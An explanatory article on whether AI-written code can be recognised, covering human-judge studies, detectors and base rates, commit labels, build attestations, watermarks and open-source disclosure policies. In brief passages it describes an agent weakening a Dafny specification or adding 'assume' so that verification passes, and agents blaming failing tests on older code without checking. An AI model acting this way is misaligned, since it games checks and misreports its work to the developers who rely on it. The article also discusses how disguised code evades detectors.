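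Language models can now write long machine-checked proofs, which removes much of that labour. In systems such as Lean and Isabelle, a small program checks every step of the proof and rejects any that doesn't follow, so the user doesn't need to trust the model that wrote it. The user still needs to check that the proof proves the right thing. An agent told to make Dafny accept a program might weaken the specification or add an "assume" statement, which makes Dafny accept a condition without proof.

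A text search will find every "assume", but checking the specification takes a person who knows what the program is for. In the discount example, that person can compare the specification's two lines with the shop's policy in a minute. The specification of a database or browser would be far longer, and a wrong number in it would be much easier to miss.

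## Whether readers and detectors can tell that an AI wrote the code

Tests, audits and proofs work the same way whoever wrote the program. But some people need to know the code's origin for its own sake, and others ask because they expect AI-written code to be worse. Both groups tend to start by reading some of the code and judging whether it looks AI-written.

### How well people guess

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, asked developers whether a human or an AI had written each of 20 short functions. Ten came from open-source projects, and GPT-3.5 had written the other ten in April 2023. The 21 people who judged Python were right 50 percent of the time, and the 23 who judged Java were right 49.75 percent of the time. They guessed "human" more often than "AI", mistaking 58.86 percent of the AI's functions for human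 work and 41.59 percent of the human functions for AI work.

When explaining their answers, most participants mentioned coding style or the logic of the code, and a few said they had relied on intuition. One thought that ChatGPT preferred long variable names, and another that it seldom wrote very long lines. Such habits may be real on average but too weak to identify the author of a single function. The researchers had removed all comments, which probably made the task harder than it would be in practice.

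Other early tests gave similar results. In an online survey in March 2023, 27 developers with at least five years' experience got 47.1 percent of the code-only questions right. Because "unclear" was an allowed answer, someone who chose it often would score below 50 percent even with some skill. In *ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024), 20 people, most with a master's degree or doctorate, did slightly worse than chance on 20 Python snippets.

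Teachers have done better. In *Student Mastery or AI Deception?* (2023), instructors and teaching assistants judged 32 solutions to four programming assignments. They recognised 69 percent of the AI solutions and wrongly flagged 22 percent of the students' solutions. Results varied a lot from person to person, and those with more experience did better.

The best result comes from a physics course at Durham University. In *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance*, Yeadon, Testrow and Peach (2024) mixed 50 student submissions with 50 that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had produced in whole or part. Three markers judged all 100 without knowing which were which, and were right 89, 77 and 90 percent of the time, an average of 85.3 percent.

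The Durham markers had advantages that the developers in the other experiments lacked. They knew the assignment and had many answers to compare. They could also use quality as a clue, because students averaged between 91 and 92 percent and the best group of AI submissions averaged only 81. The AI's work looked more human as its quality improved. On a scale from 0 ("definitely AI") to 3 ("definitely human"), the markers gave GPT-3.5's unaided work an average of 0.03, and GPT-4's work with carefully written instructions 1.17. Each submission was a PDF of 14 graphs that the code had drawn, so the experiment may show little about recognising code.

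That clue probably no longer works. At Purdue University in 2026, staff on an introductory C course treated code that was too advanced as suspicious. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, describe a program that looks for features the course has not taught and ignores those that are common in the class. It also looks for bursts of at least 30 new lines added at 15 or more lines a minute, which suggest pasting. The program only ranks students for review. Three staff members then separately examined the highest-ranked students' work, including its saved intermediate versions, and agreed on a verdict.

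They flagged 267 of 584 students. Nobody knew independently which students had used AI, so the accuracy of these verdicts is unknown, but some indirect evidence supports them. Flagged students averaged 61.9 percent in supervised exams, compared with 73.5 percent for the others. The program's average score was 1.1 in 2020 and 0.5 in 2022, before students had capable AI assistants, and 11.9 in 2026. Its scores in 2022 were also almost unrelated to exam results, so it wasn't simply picking out weak students. Staff cleared a few high scorers after finding an innocent explanation, such as text pasted from the assignment.

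All the experiments in which the researchers knew whether an AI had written the code used OpenAI models that are now years out of date. There appears to be no comparable published test of whether people can recognize code written by 2025 and 2026 models.

### What a verdict is worth

Accuracy alone doesn't tell you how far to believe a verdict. You also need to know how common AI-written code was to begin with, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

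odds after the verdict = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance that AI-written code gets the verdict "AI", divided by the chance that human-written code does. The developers whom Xu, Ni and colleagues tested said "AI" for 41.14 percent of AI-written functions and 41.59 percent of human-written ones. The ratio is 0.4114/0.4159, or about 0.99, so a verdict of "AI" from one of these developers should barely change your estimate of whether AI wrote the function.

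Suppose a cue appears in 90 percent of AI-written files and 10 percent of human-written ones, and AI wrote a fifth of the files. Of 1,000 files, 200 are AI-written, and 180 of those show the cue. So do 80 of the 800 human-written files. A file with the cue therefore has a 180 in 260 chance of being AI-written, or 69 percent. Almost a third of the files with the cue are human-written, even though most people would call the cue 90 percent accurate.

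The base rate of AI use in coding varies a great deal by place and year. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* puts the share of AI-assisted coding in the United States at around 5 percent in 2022 and nearly 30 percent in late 2024. In Sonar's most recent survey, developers attributed 65 percent of their committed code to AI.

| Who or what says "AI" | Likelihood ratio | Chance it is right if AI wrote 5% | If AI wrote 20% | If AI wrote 65% |
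|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers tested by Xu, Ni and colleagues | 0.99 | 5% | 20% | 65% |
| Instructors in *Student Mastery or AI Deception?* | 3.1 | 14% | 44% | 85% |
| The invented cue | 9 | 32% | 69% | 94% |

If AI had written a fifth of the homework, more than half of the instructors' accusations would be against students who had done their own work. If it had written 65 percent, most accusations would be right, but mainly because most of the homework would be AI-written.

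The Durham markers' most confident verdicts have the same weakness. Half of the submissions in the test were students' own work, and students had produced 8.4 percent of the submissions that markers called "definitely AI". If only a tenth of the submissions had involved AI, equally skilled markers would have been wrong in about 45 percent of their "definitely AI" verdicts.

### How detectors work

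An AI-code detector uses one or more of three methods. The simplest measures features of style, such as the length of lines and names, the share of blank lines, or how deeply conditions are nested, and then weights the measurements with a statistical formula.

A second method uses a language model to measure how predictable the code is. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and symbols. If a model gives the tokens of a file the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, the file's perplexity is

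exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₜ) / *t*).

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Detectors use perplexity on the assumption that a language model can predict another model's code more easily than human code. Some detectors also make small changes to the code and measure how much its probability falls, because the drop tends to be larger for machine-written text than for human-written text.

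The third method is to train a model on many code samples labelled "human" or "AI". The trained classifier can pick up patterns that nobody thought to count, but it can also pick up incidental differences between the two sets of samples. If all the AI samples solve programming puzzles and the human ones don't, it may learn to recognise puzzles rather than AI-written code.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, combine the second and third methods. They start from one small language model and make two versions of it, training one on AI-written files and the other on human-written files. Each token then gets the score

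*s* = log *p*(AI version) − log *p*(human version).

A closing bracket scores 0 if both versions give it a probability of 0.95, so predictability alone doesn't make code look machine-made. A word in a comment scores log 3, or about 1.1, if the AI version gives it a probability of 0.30 and the human version 0.10. The file's result is the average of these scores. The researchers also trained components that combine the scores within a line or a block of lines.

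The detector was tested on files by recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, with its threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of human files. It caught 48.4 percent of the files with AI-written code, averaged over six ways of using a model. Six older methods based on how predictable the code is each caught fewer than 1 percent. They failed because the code that AI wrote from a specification was no more predictable than the human code.

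A detector that catches 48.4 percent of AI-written files and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written ones is about 48 times as likely to flag an AI-written file as a human-written one. If AI wrote a fifth of the files, a flagged file would have a 92 percent chance of being AI-written. A file that passed would have a 12 percent chance, so a pass is much weaker evidence than a flag.

The detector relied heavily on comments, which anyone trying to avoid detection can easily delete. Without comments, the simplest version's catch rate fell from 47.1 to 21.4 percent.

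General-purpose language models can also be used as detectors by having them rate how likely it is that an AI wrote a piece of code. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), these ratings averaged 80 to 86 for AI answers to one programming exercise, depending on the prompt used to generate them, and 59.5 for real students' answers. On a second exercise, the students' answers averaged 73.1. AI work was rated higher on average, but a teacher who treated anything above 50 as AI-written would wrongly accuse many students. Telling the AI to imitate a beginner's mistakes made its answers easier to detect on the first exercise and harder on the second.

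### Code unlike the training examples

Detectors do worst on code unlike their training data. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled two million samples in nine programming languages for *AICD Bench*, with AI code from 77 models. In one experiment, they trained detectors on solutions to programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and other kinds of program.

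They scored the detectors by macro F1. An F1 score combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of AI code that gets flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 averages this with the equivalent score for human code, and 1 is perfect. Random guessing on the whole test scored 0.46.

| Code in the test | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar languages, puzzle solutions | 0.63 |
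| Unfamiliar languages, puzzle solutions | 0.42 |
| Familiar languages, research code and ordinary software | 0.20 |
| Unfamiliar languages, research code and ordinary software | 0.21 |

The detectors' performance fell more on new kinds of program than on new languages. They had learned to rely on features such as the standard opening lines of a puzzle solution, which have little to do with who wrote it. *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026), a competition entry, reports an F1 of 0.99 on code like the detector's training examples and 0.35 on unfamiliar languages and kinds of program. On the unfamiliar code, the detector still caught 88 percent of what AI had written, but nearly four out of five of its flags were wrong.

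A change in the kind of code may hurt a detector's performance more than a change in the model that wrote it. Xu, Liu and colleagues built a detector that did about as well on code from four new models as on code from the four it was trained on, provided the task and the source of the files stayed the same. On DroidCollection, which other researchers had assembled differently, its best version caught only 14.5 percent of AI-involved code with 1 percent false alarms. After further training on examples from DroidCollection, it caught 94.0 percent. Xu, Liu and colleagues conclude that much of what detectors learn is specific to how each collection was produced. For a developer checking a stranger's repository, the result without further training is the relevant one, because nobody has labelled examples from that repository to train the detector on.

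However, false alarms on ordinary human code can be rare. On 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, the same detector wrongly flagged between 0.55 and 0.81 percent, depending on the version. But the rate for one programming language was about ten times the overall rate, so people who write in it would face many more false accusations if the same threshold were used for every language.

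### Disguised code and mixed files

So far, researchers have mostly tested detectors on code that nobody had tried to disguise. *Droid* (2025), which introduced DroidCollection, points out that earlier work had neglected AI code deliberately made to look human. Orel and colleagues built on that collection and included such code, from models that researchers had told or trained to write like people. The best detector, which was trained on examples of disguised code, put 72.2 percent of the disguised samples in the right category and labelled only 7.3 percent of them human.

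But the same detector also wrongly put 23.3 percent of the human-written code in one of the three categories that involve AI. If AI had a hand in a fifth of all files, about half the files the detector flagged would be purely human, even if it caught every file that involved AI. A detector can always catch more disguised code by flagging files more readily, but it then flags more human code too.

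Most working programmers who use AI produce files of mixed authorship, which are even harder to classify. In *HybridCodeAuthorship*, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) took 4,196 Python files that people had written before 2020 and had language models replace selected passages. AI wrote about 17 percent of the lines in the resulting collection. One leading detector, DroidDetect, flagged nearly every line. On the substantial lines in files that GPT-OSS-120b had modified, it caught 99.4 percent of the AI's lines, but only 26.6 percent of the lines it flagged were AI-written. The other detector they tested, AIGCode Detector, reached F1 scores of at most 0.56 on single lines and 0.48 on longer passages.

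Xu, Liu and colleagues later raised the best line-level F1 on this collection to 0.625. Even so, given one AI line and one human line, their detector would score the AI line higher only about 59 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Many of the AI passages were only two lines long, which gives a detector little to measure. A model that fills a gap in a human file also follows the surrounding names and layout, so its lines look more like the author's than a whole AI-written file would.

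Some tools highlight the lines they suspect, which makes their results look more precise than they are. The line-level version of the same detector flagged 17.33 percent of lines in the pre-2022 files, even though people wrote every line. If a tool marks about one line in six of a student's code as AI-written, the student might still have written all of it.

### When reading more files helps

A reader who suspects one file will naturally open others. Suppose five files all show the invented cue, which has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the files were independent evidence, you could multiply the ratios to get 9⁵, or 59,049. Starting from a one-in-five chance that an AI wrote the code, you'd then be practically certain that it did.

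But files by the same author are not independent. Suppose a tenth of human programmers write in a tidy, heavily commented style that triggers the cue in every file, and the rest never trigger it. Suppose also that nine-tenths of AI-written codebases trigger it in every file, and the rest never do. Five suspicious files then give no more information than one, and the probability that an AI wrote the code stays at 69 percent. Real codebases fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and a reader seldom knows where.

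Using several detectors has the same limit. Among the errors in their puzzle-trained test, Orel and colleagues found human samples that every detector had called AI-written, but no AI sample that every detector had called human. The misjudged human code differed from the human code in the training examples but had no obvious machine-like features. Every detector could therefore flag the work of a programmer with unusual habits, and their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

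Larger samples are more useful for estimating how much of a body of code is AI-written, if you know the detector's error rates. Let *f* be the share of files it flags, *c* the share of AI files it catches and *w* the share of human files it wrongly flags. Then

estimated AI share = (*f* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

With the invented cue, 26 percent of files get flagged, and the formula gives (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 20 percent, the correct figure. The formula corrects the total for wrong flags and missed files, but it doesn't show which flagged files are mistakes. A detector can therefore be good enough for a study of many developers but not for accusing one of them. The Utrecht University study, for example, used a trained model on more than 30 million Python contributions by about 160,000 developers.

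The estimate still depends on error rates measured on similar code. If the cue appeared in 15 percent of human-written files and you assumed 10 percent, you would estimate that 25 percent of the files were AI-written when the true share was 20 percent. Reading more files wouldn't correct this error.

### What origin tells you about quality

If you did know that an AI had written a program, you could look up how AI code compares with human code on average. One large comparison, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), found that the AI code was simpler and more repetitive than the human code, with more unused constructs and leftover debugging code. It also had more high-severity security weaknesses. The human code had more design and maintenance problems.

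The extended version, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), compared 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. Each pair had a human function from an open-source project and one that a model wrote from the same description. The AI functions had roughly half as many lines and branches. In Python and Java, the models' code again had more security warnings, and more severe ones. But in C, where programmers manage memory themselves, the human code had more high-severity warnings, so a rule such as "AI code is less secure" would have been misleading there.

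The comparison within each pair is not quite fair. The models were given only a short description, while the human functions were developed in real projects and may have had to handle cases that the description left out, which could explain some of the difference in length. The main results also come from older models, including DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. Improta and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and checking programs reported defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third. But those tasks came from a set chosen for being prone to such problems, so the rates don't describe the model's everyday code.

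AI-written and human-written code look more alike when people have accepted the code into real projects. Mao and colleagues found that likely AI-written code in such projects had much the same structure as the human code they matched it with, but more comments. Which of the two had more security problems again depended on the programming language.

These comparisons also need correct labels. *AgenTag* (2026) reports that at least 5 percent of the supposedly human pull requests in AIDev, the collection that Duma and colleagues used to study reviews, carry explicit signs of AI authorship. Including AI work in the human group will usually make the two groups look more similar than they are.

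A real difference in average quality between AI and human programs is weak evidence about any one program. Suppose quality scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and AI programs average half a standard deviation lower, which researchers usually call a medium-sized difference. A randomly chosen AI program would then be better than a randomly chosen human one 36 percent of the time.

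A reader who guesses from style that AI wrote a file, and then judges the file's quality from that guess, makes two uncertain inferences. Suppose 15 percent of AI-written files and 10 percent of human-written ones have a serious defect, and AI wrote a fifth of the files. A file picked at random has an 11 percent chance of a serious defect. If it shows the hypothetical style cue, the probability that AI wrote it is 69 percent, and its chance of a defect rises to 13.5 percent. Knowing for certain that AI wrote it would raise that chance only to 15 percent. These defect rates are invented, but AI code would have to be many times worse than human code for a reader to learn much about its defects from a glance at its style.

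Knowing that an AI wrote the code is more useful for deciding what to check. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote a Python web application has a reason to look first for user input that reaches a database command unchecked, because Improta and colleagues found that weaknesses of this general type were among the most common in Claude Opus 4.8's answers. The reviewer would still have to check for them, as they would if a person had written the application.

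## Records of where code came from

Readers don't have to guess whether AI wrote a file if the people or tools that made it recorded this at the time. The table lists four kinds of provenance record, from easiest to hardest to falsify.

| Record | Who writes it | What it covers | How it fails | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The developer | Whatever the developer mentions | The developer leaves it out or gets it wrong | Only that it exists |
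| Commit label | Usually the coding tool | One commit | Someone switches it off, or the tool adds it by mistake | Whether anyone changed the commit later |
| Line record or saved session | The coding tool | Single lines, or the whole exchange with the agent | Edits make it out of date, or nobody shares it | Whether the recorded edits match the code |
| Signed build attestation | The service that builds the program | The step from source code to released file | Attackers take over the service or steal its key | The signature, the file and the source commit |

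The last kind of record covers a different step from the others. It can show which source code a program came from, but not who or what wrote that code.

### What developers declare

The simplest record is a comment such as "This function was mostly written by Copilot". In *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*, Kashif, Liang and Tahir (2025) collected 613 files with such comments from GitHub. In about 70 percent of the files, the comment was directly above the passage it described. In the rest, it applied to the whole file, so a reader often couldn't tell which parts a person had written.

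In autumn 2024 the researchers also surveyed 111 developers who used AI to write code. Only 13.5 percent always declared it, while 63.1 percent sometimes did and 23.4 percent never did. The most common reason for declaring it, given by 28 people, was to keep track of the code for later review and debugging. Another 23 mentioned transparency or ethics. Of those who gave reasons against declaring it, 13 said they had changed the code so much that it was their own, and 13 thought a declaration was unnecessary. One of them said that nobody declares the use of a spell-checker.

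These rates are probably too high for developers in general, because the researchers invited contributors to the repositories where they had found declarations. Counts from public projects are much lower. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) covers eight mainstream scientific Python projects, all of which ask contributors to disclose AI use. In the median project, 4.56 percent of pull requests in 2026 had a disclosure. In 11 quantum-computing projects, only three of which ask for disclosure, the median was 0.43 percent. One project had disclosures on half of its commits in 2026, but a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

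Developers in Sonar's latest survey credited AI with most of their committed code, so a lot of AI use probably goes undeclared, even though the survey covered different people.

### Labels that tools add to commits

A tool can label every commit automatically, so the record doesn't depend on developers, who forget to write comments. By default, Claude Code adds to each commit message a line that begins "Co-Authored-By: Claude" and names the model. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports about 7.8 million commits with this label in 13 months.

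Git, the program that manages most repositories, gives each commit an identifier calculated from its files, its message and the commits before it. Deleting a label from an old commit therefore changes the identifiers of that commit and every commit that builds on it, which people with an earlier copy of the repository can notice. But if a developer switches the label off before committing, the commit history doesn't show it.

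The label crediting AI is easy to remove. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that Claude Code's users can replace it with any text, and that Cursor's users and administrators can turn theirs off. Some projects forbid such labels. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined the instruction files for agents in 6,006 popular repositories. Of the files with rules about commit messages, 7.4 percent forbade crediting AI and 3.5 percent required it. Rules about pull-request descriptions more often required disclosure (5.7 percent) than forbade it (1.9 percent). A language model sorted the rules, so the exact figures may be off.

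A label can also be false. In April 2026 Microsoft changed the default settings of its code editor, Visual Studio Code, to credit its Copilot assistant as a co-author. According to It's FOSS, a Linux news site, developers found the credit on their commits even when they had disabled the editor's AI features. Microsoft reversed the change after complaints, as TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* reports.

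Missing labels are hard to reconstruct. Horikawa and colleagues hid the labels on commits by five agents and trained programs to tell them apart from unlabelled commits. Only a third of the commits that the best program flagged had carried an agent's label. Some of the others may also have been AI-written, since the researchers had to count every unlabelled commit as human. The programs relied mainly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. Claude Code's messages typically had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages in the same repositories. A user could tell the agent to write shorter ones.

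Horikawa and colleagues also describe a dispute over a pull request to an open-source media player. The pull request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and none of its commits carried an AI label. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The maintainer thought AI had probably generated the whole change and closed the request. The available evidence was not enough to determine who was right.

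### How Lutris lost its labels and got them back

Lutris is a program for installing and running games on Linux. Early in 2026, a user asked on its GitHub page "is lutris slop now" and pointed to a growing number of AI-generated commits. The program's creator replied that Claude had been a great help in catching up on work missed through illness and depression, and that more than 30 years of programming experience kept the result from being slop.

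The creator of Lutris expected complaints and removed Claude's co-author labels. A few days later, the creator wrote in a reply, "So good luck figuring out what's generated and what is not". GamingOnLinux's *Lutris now being built with Claude AI* (2026) reported this in March, and many readers were angrier about the concealment than about the AI. By March 13 the creator had put the labels back, "since it's such a big fuss".

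The creator first removed the labels because they attracted criticism, then restored them because their absence attracted more. A developer who had switched them off from the start and said nothing would probably have avoided the argument. Where users dislike AI, developers who label its code honestly therefore risk criticism they could avoid by staying quiet, and a missing label doesn't show who wrote the code.

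### Line records and saved sessions

A commit label covers the whole commit, including any lines a person typed. A coding tool can keep a finer record by noting which lines the agent wrote each time it changes a file. Git's "blame" command shows only which commit last changed each line, so a person who just re-indents an AI-written function may get credit for writing it.

Line records go out of date as people edit. If a developer rewrites half of a line or moves a function to another file, the tool needs a rule for deciding whose work it now is. The tool also can't identify code that the developer pasted from a chatbot in a browser. Some tools store their records in Git's "notes", which Git doesn't send to other copies of the repository unless someone configures it to.

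A saved session contains the developer's prompts, the agent's replies, the commands it ran and their output. A reviewer can use it to check the agent's account of its own work. For example, if an agent blames a failing test on older code, the session would show whether it had checked this; the agents in *FeatureArc* seldom had. A reviewer can also compare the recorded edits with the committed files and run the recorded tests again. Running the prompt again proves little, because a model usually writes something different each time.

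Sessions can contain passwords or customers' data, so a team may have good reasons to delete or trim them. An ordinary log is also a text file, so its owner can edit it. If the tool's maker signed the log, a reader could detect later changes, but would still have to trust that the log was complete.

### Signed build attestations

Most users download a finished program and never see its source code. A build attestation is a statement that links the program to its source. In-toto, an open framework for recording how software was made, defines a common format for these statements. Each one identifies a file by its digest and makes a claim about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what the claim should contain for a build, including which service built the file, from which source commit and with which settings.

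The build service signs the statement with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the service signed it and that nobody has altered it since. SLSA's first build level requires only that the statement exist. The second also requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third requires that service to keep builds from interfering with each other or reaching the secret key.

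A user who wants to verify a download makes three checks:

- The signature belongs to a build service the user trusts.
- The digest in the statement matches the downloaded file.
- The statement names the expected repository and commit.

All three checks can pass even when the build service is under attack. In 2020 SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, distributed updates that contained a back door. Attackers had planted a program on its build system that swapped a source file during the build. SolarWinds then signed the result, so the signature was genuine even though the updates didn't match the company's source code.

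### One change, from prompt to release

Suppose a developer at the online shop tells an agent, "Give members at levels 3 and 4 a 10 percent discount", and forgets level 2.

1. Prompt: The agent's session log saves the instruction. If the developer had used a chatbot in a browser and pasted the answer, the repository would have no log.
2. Edit: The agent writes the function and a test, and the tool records the lines. The developer then reformats the file, and the tool may now credit some of those lines to the developer.
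3. Commit: The tool adds its label, unless someone has switched it off.
4. Merge: The team "squashes" several commits into one. The new message may leave out the label, and line records that refer to the old commits may no longer lead anywhere.
5. Build: The build service produces the program and signs an attestation naming the merged commit. If a programmer builds the release on a laptop instead, there may be no attestation.
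6. Release: The shop's server checks the attestation before installing the program. If nobody has set up that check, the server will accept a substitute just as readily.

If every link holds, an investigator can follow the running program back to the original prompt. But even a perfect record shows only how the code was made and checked, not that it is correct. In this case, customers at level 2 still pay full price, but the record shows that the developer made the mistake and the agent did as it was told, which nobody could learn from the function alone.

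### Watermarks

A watermark puts the record into the code itself. A language model usually has several plausible choices for its next token. In a method Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the model's operator uses the preceding token and a secret rule to put part of the vocabulary, say half, on a "green" list, and the model slightly favours green tokens. In 200 tokens of unmarked code, about 100 will be green by chance. If 140 are green, someone who knows the rule can be almost certain that the code is marked, because a count that high would occur by chance less than once in ten million times.

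Short code gives much weaker evidence. Fourteen green tokens out of 20 is the same share, but chance produces at least that many about 6 percent of the time. Editing also weakens the mark. If a developer replaces half of the 200 tokens, about 120 will be green. Chance would produce at least that many about 0.3 percent of the time, or around 30 false alarms in 10,000 human-written files.

Code is harder to watermark than prose because the rules of a programming language, and the names already in use, often leave only one sensible next token. Favouring a different token to add the watermark could break the program. The operator can limit the watermark to places where there is a real choice, but a short function may have few of them. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

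### What projects ask for

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked for rules about AI in 1,000 popular GitHub repositories and found them in 118. They counted 60 policies (51 percent) that require contributors to disclose AI use. That count is slightly high because it includes Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications, whose policy only encourages disclosure. Other policies require disclosure only for "significant" or "substantial" use, without defining those terms.

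Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, has one of the strictest disclosure rules. Contributors must disclose any use of AI, name the tool and say how much of the work it did. They must also be able to explain their changes without AI's help. ClickHouse, a database project, treats AI as an ordinary tool that contributors don't need to mention.

Projects enforce such rules mostly by refusing contributions. OWASP, a software-security organisation, warns that it may close or delete undeclared AI work sent to its collection of security guides. The FastAPI project, which develops a toolkit for web services, may close AI-generated submissions and block accounts. Fedora, a version of Linux, and LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, also have AI policies. But maintainers can only act on AI use they know about or suspect.

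The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, tried a disclosure rule and gave it up within a year. Contributors were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model version. The rule came out of a meeting of maintainers in late 2025 and took effect with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Sasha Levin, who wrote the rule, had promised to put it in writing but not to enforce it.

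In July 2026 Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated a proposal to shorten the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Its author argued that naming models gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before accepting changes. In an earlier mailing-list discussion of the proposal, another developer, Vlastimil Babka, pointed out that nobody could enforce the tagging rule, because a contributor who left out the tag could deny having used AI.

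By October, about 10 percent of the 18,533 commits in the nearly finished Linux 7.3 carried the tag, but Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that AI use was probably much wider. The true share is unknown, but if it was 40 percent and every tag was accurate, a third of the untagged commits were also AI-assisted.

Levin proposed dropping the requirement. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, objected that a project should state clearly what it expects even if some people ignore it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that the project would not make "stupid rules" against particular tools and that contributors only had to understand what they were doing. That is a good argument against banning AI but not against requiring disclosure, which doesn't stop anyone from using a tool. Low compliance was a better reason to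 drop the tag, because maintainers could learn little from its absence.

By November, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer included the tag or the requirement to label the author. A person is still responsible for reviewing AI-generated code and complying with the kernel's licence. That person must add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to submit the code, and AI agents must not add it. An AI assistant that finds and fixes a bug must still say explicitly if it couldn't build or test the fix.

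### What the records are good for

A reviewer can use a disclosure to decide how to read a change. Defending the tag on a mailing list, one kernel developer wrote that statistics didn't matter, only "how do I review this patch". A developer in the survey by Kashif and colleagues declared AI use so that everyone would know which code to check first if a problem came up later.

Records can help with tracing faults if they name the model and version rather than just "LLM". Suppose a team discovers that one version of a model tends to write invoice pages without checking who owns the invoice. The team can search for every commit labelled with that version and check those first. It could also compare fault rates between versions, although the differences may partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks developers gave each one.

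Licensing is a third use for these records. US copyright law protects human authorship, and the Copyright Office tells people who register a partly AI-generated work to claim only the human contribution. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, argues that without AI tags nobody will be able to tell which parts of Linux are protected, and that companies could then ignore its licence, which obliges anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code. The worry is reasonable for new code, but most of the kernel is older than coding agents, and its dated history can show that.

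Provenance records can also document what happened after the code was written. In-toto has a format for test results, so a test server can sign a statement that a particular suite passed on an exact commit. One level of SLSA's rules for source code requires review by two people. A buyer can then confirm that a supplier ran the checks it promised, rather than take the supplier's word for it. The records won't show whether the test suite was any good or how carefully the two people read the code.

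### Prejudice, and labels on everything

Some developers object that labels invite prejudice. The Lutris creator had some reason to think so, though experiments have produced mixed results on whether disclosure lowers reviewers' opinion of the author. Others say that labels lose their meaning once AI helps with nearly everything. A tag on 95 percent of commits would barely help a reviewer decide where to look.

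More detailed labels would answer the second objection. In the discussion of Corbet's proposal, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested tags such as "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which show what the model did. PicoClaw, an open-source AI assistant, requires contributors to choose between "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written". Such labels can still separate a change that a model wrote alone from one where it suggested a variable name. But they take more effort to fill in honestly, and people who leave out a simple tag will probably leave out a detailed one too.

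Prejudice is harder to prevent, but a project can avoid attaching a disclosure permanently to a contributor's work. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, requires contributors to disclose AI use but forbids AI credits in commits, according to a message on the kernel mailing list that quotes the news site LWN. Linux's maintainers reached a similar compromise, and want the information in the email that introduces a set of changes. Reviewers then have it during review, and the permanent history doesn't mark anyone's work as AI-assisted. But a programmer who traces a fault to one of those commits years later must find the original email or pull request to learn whether AI was involved.
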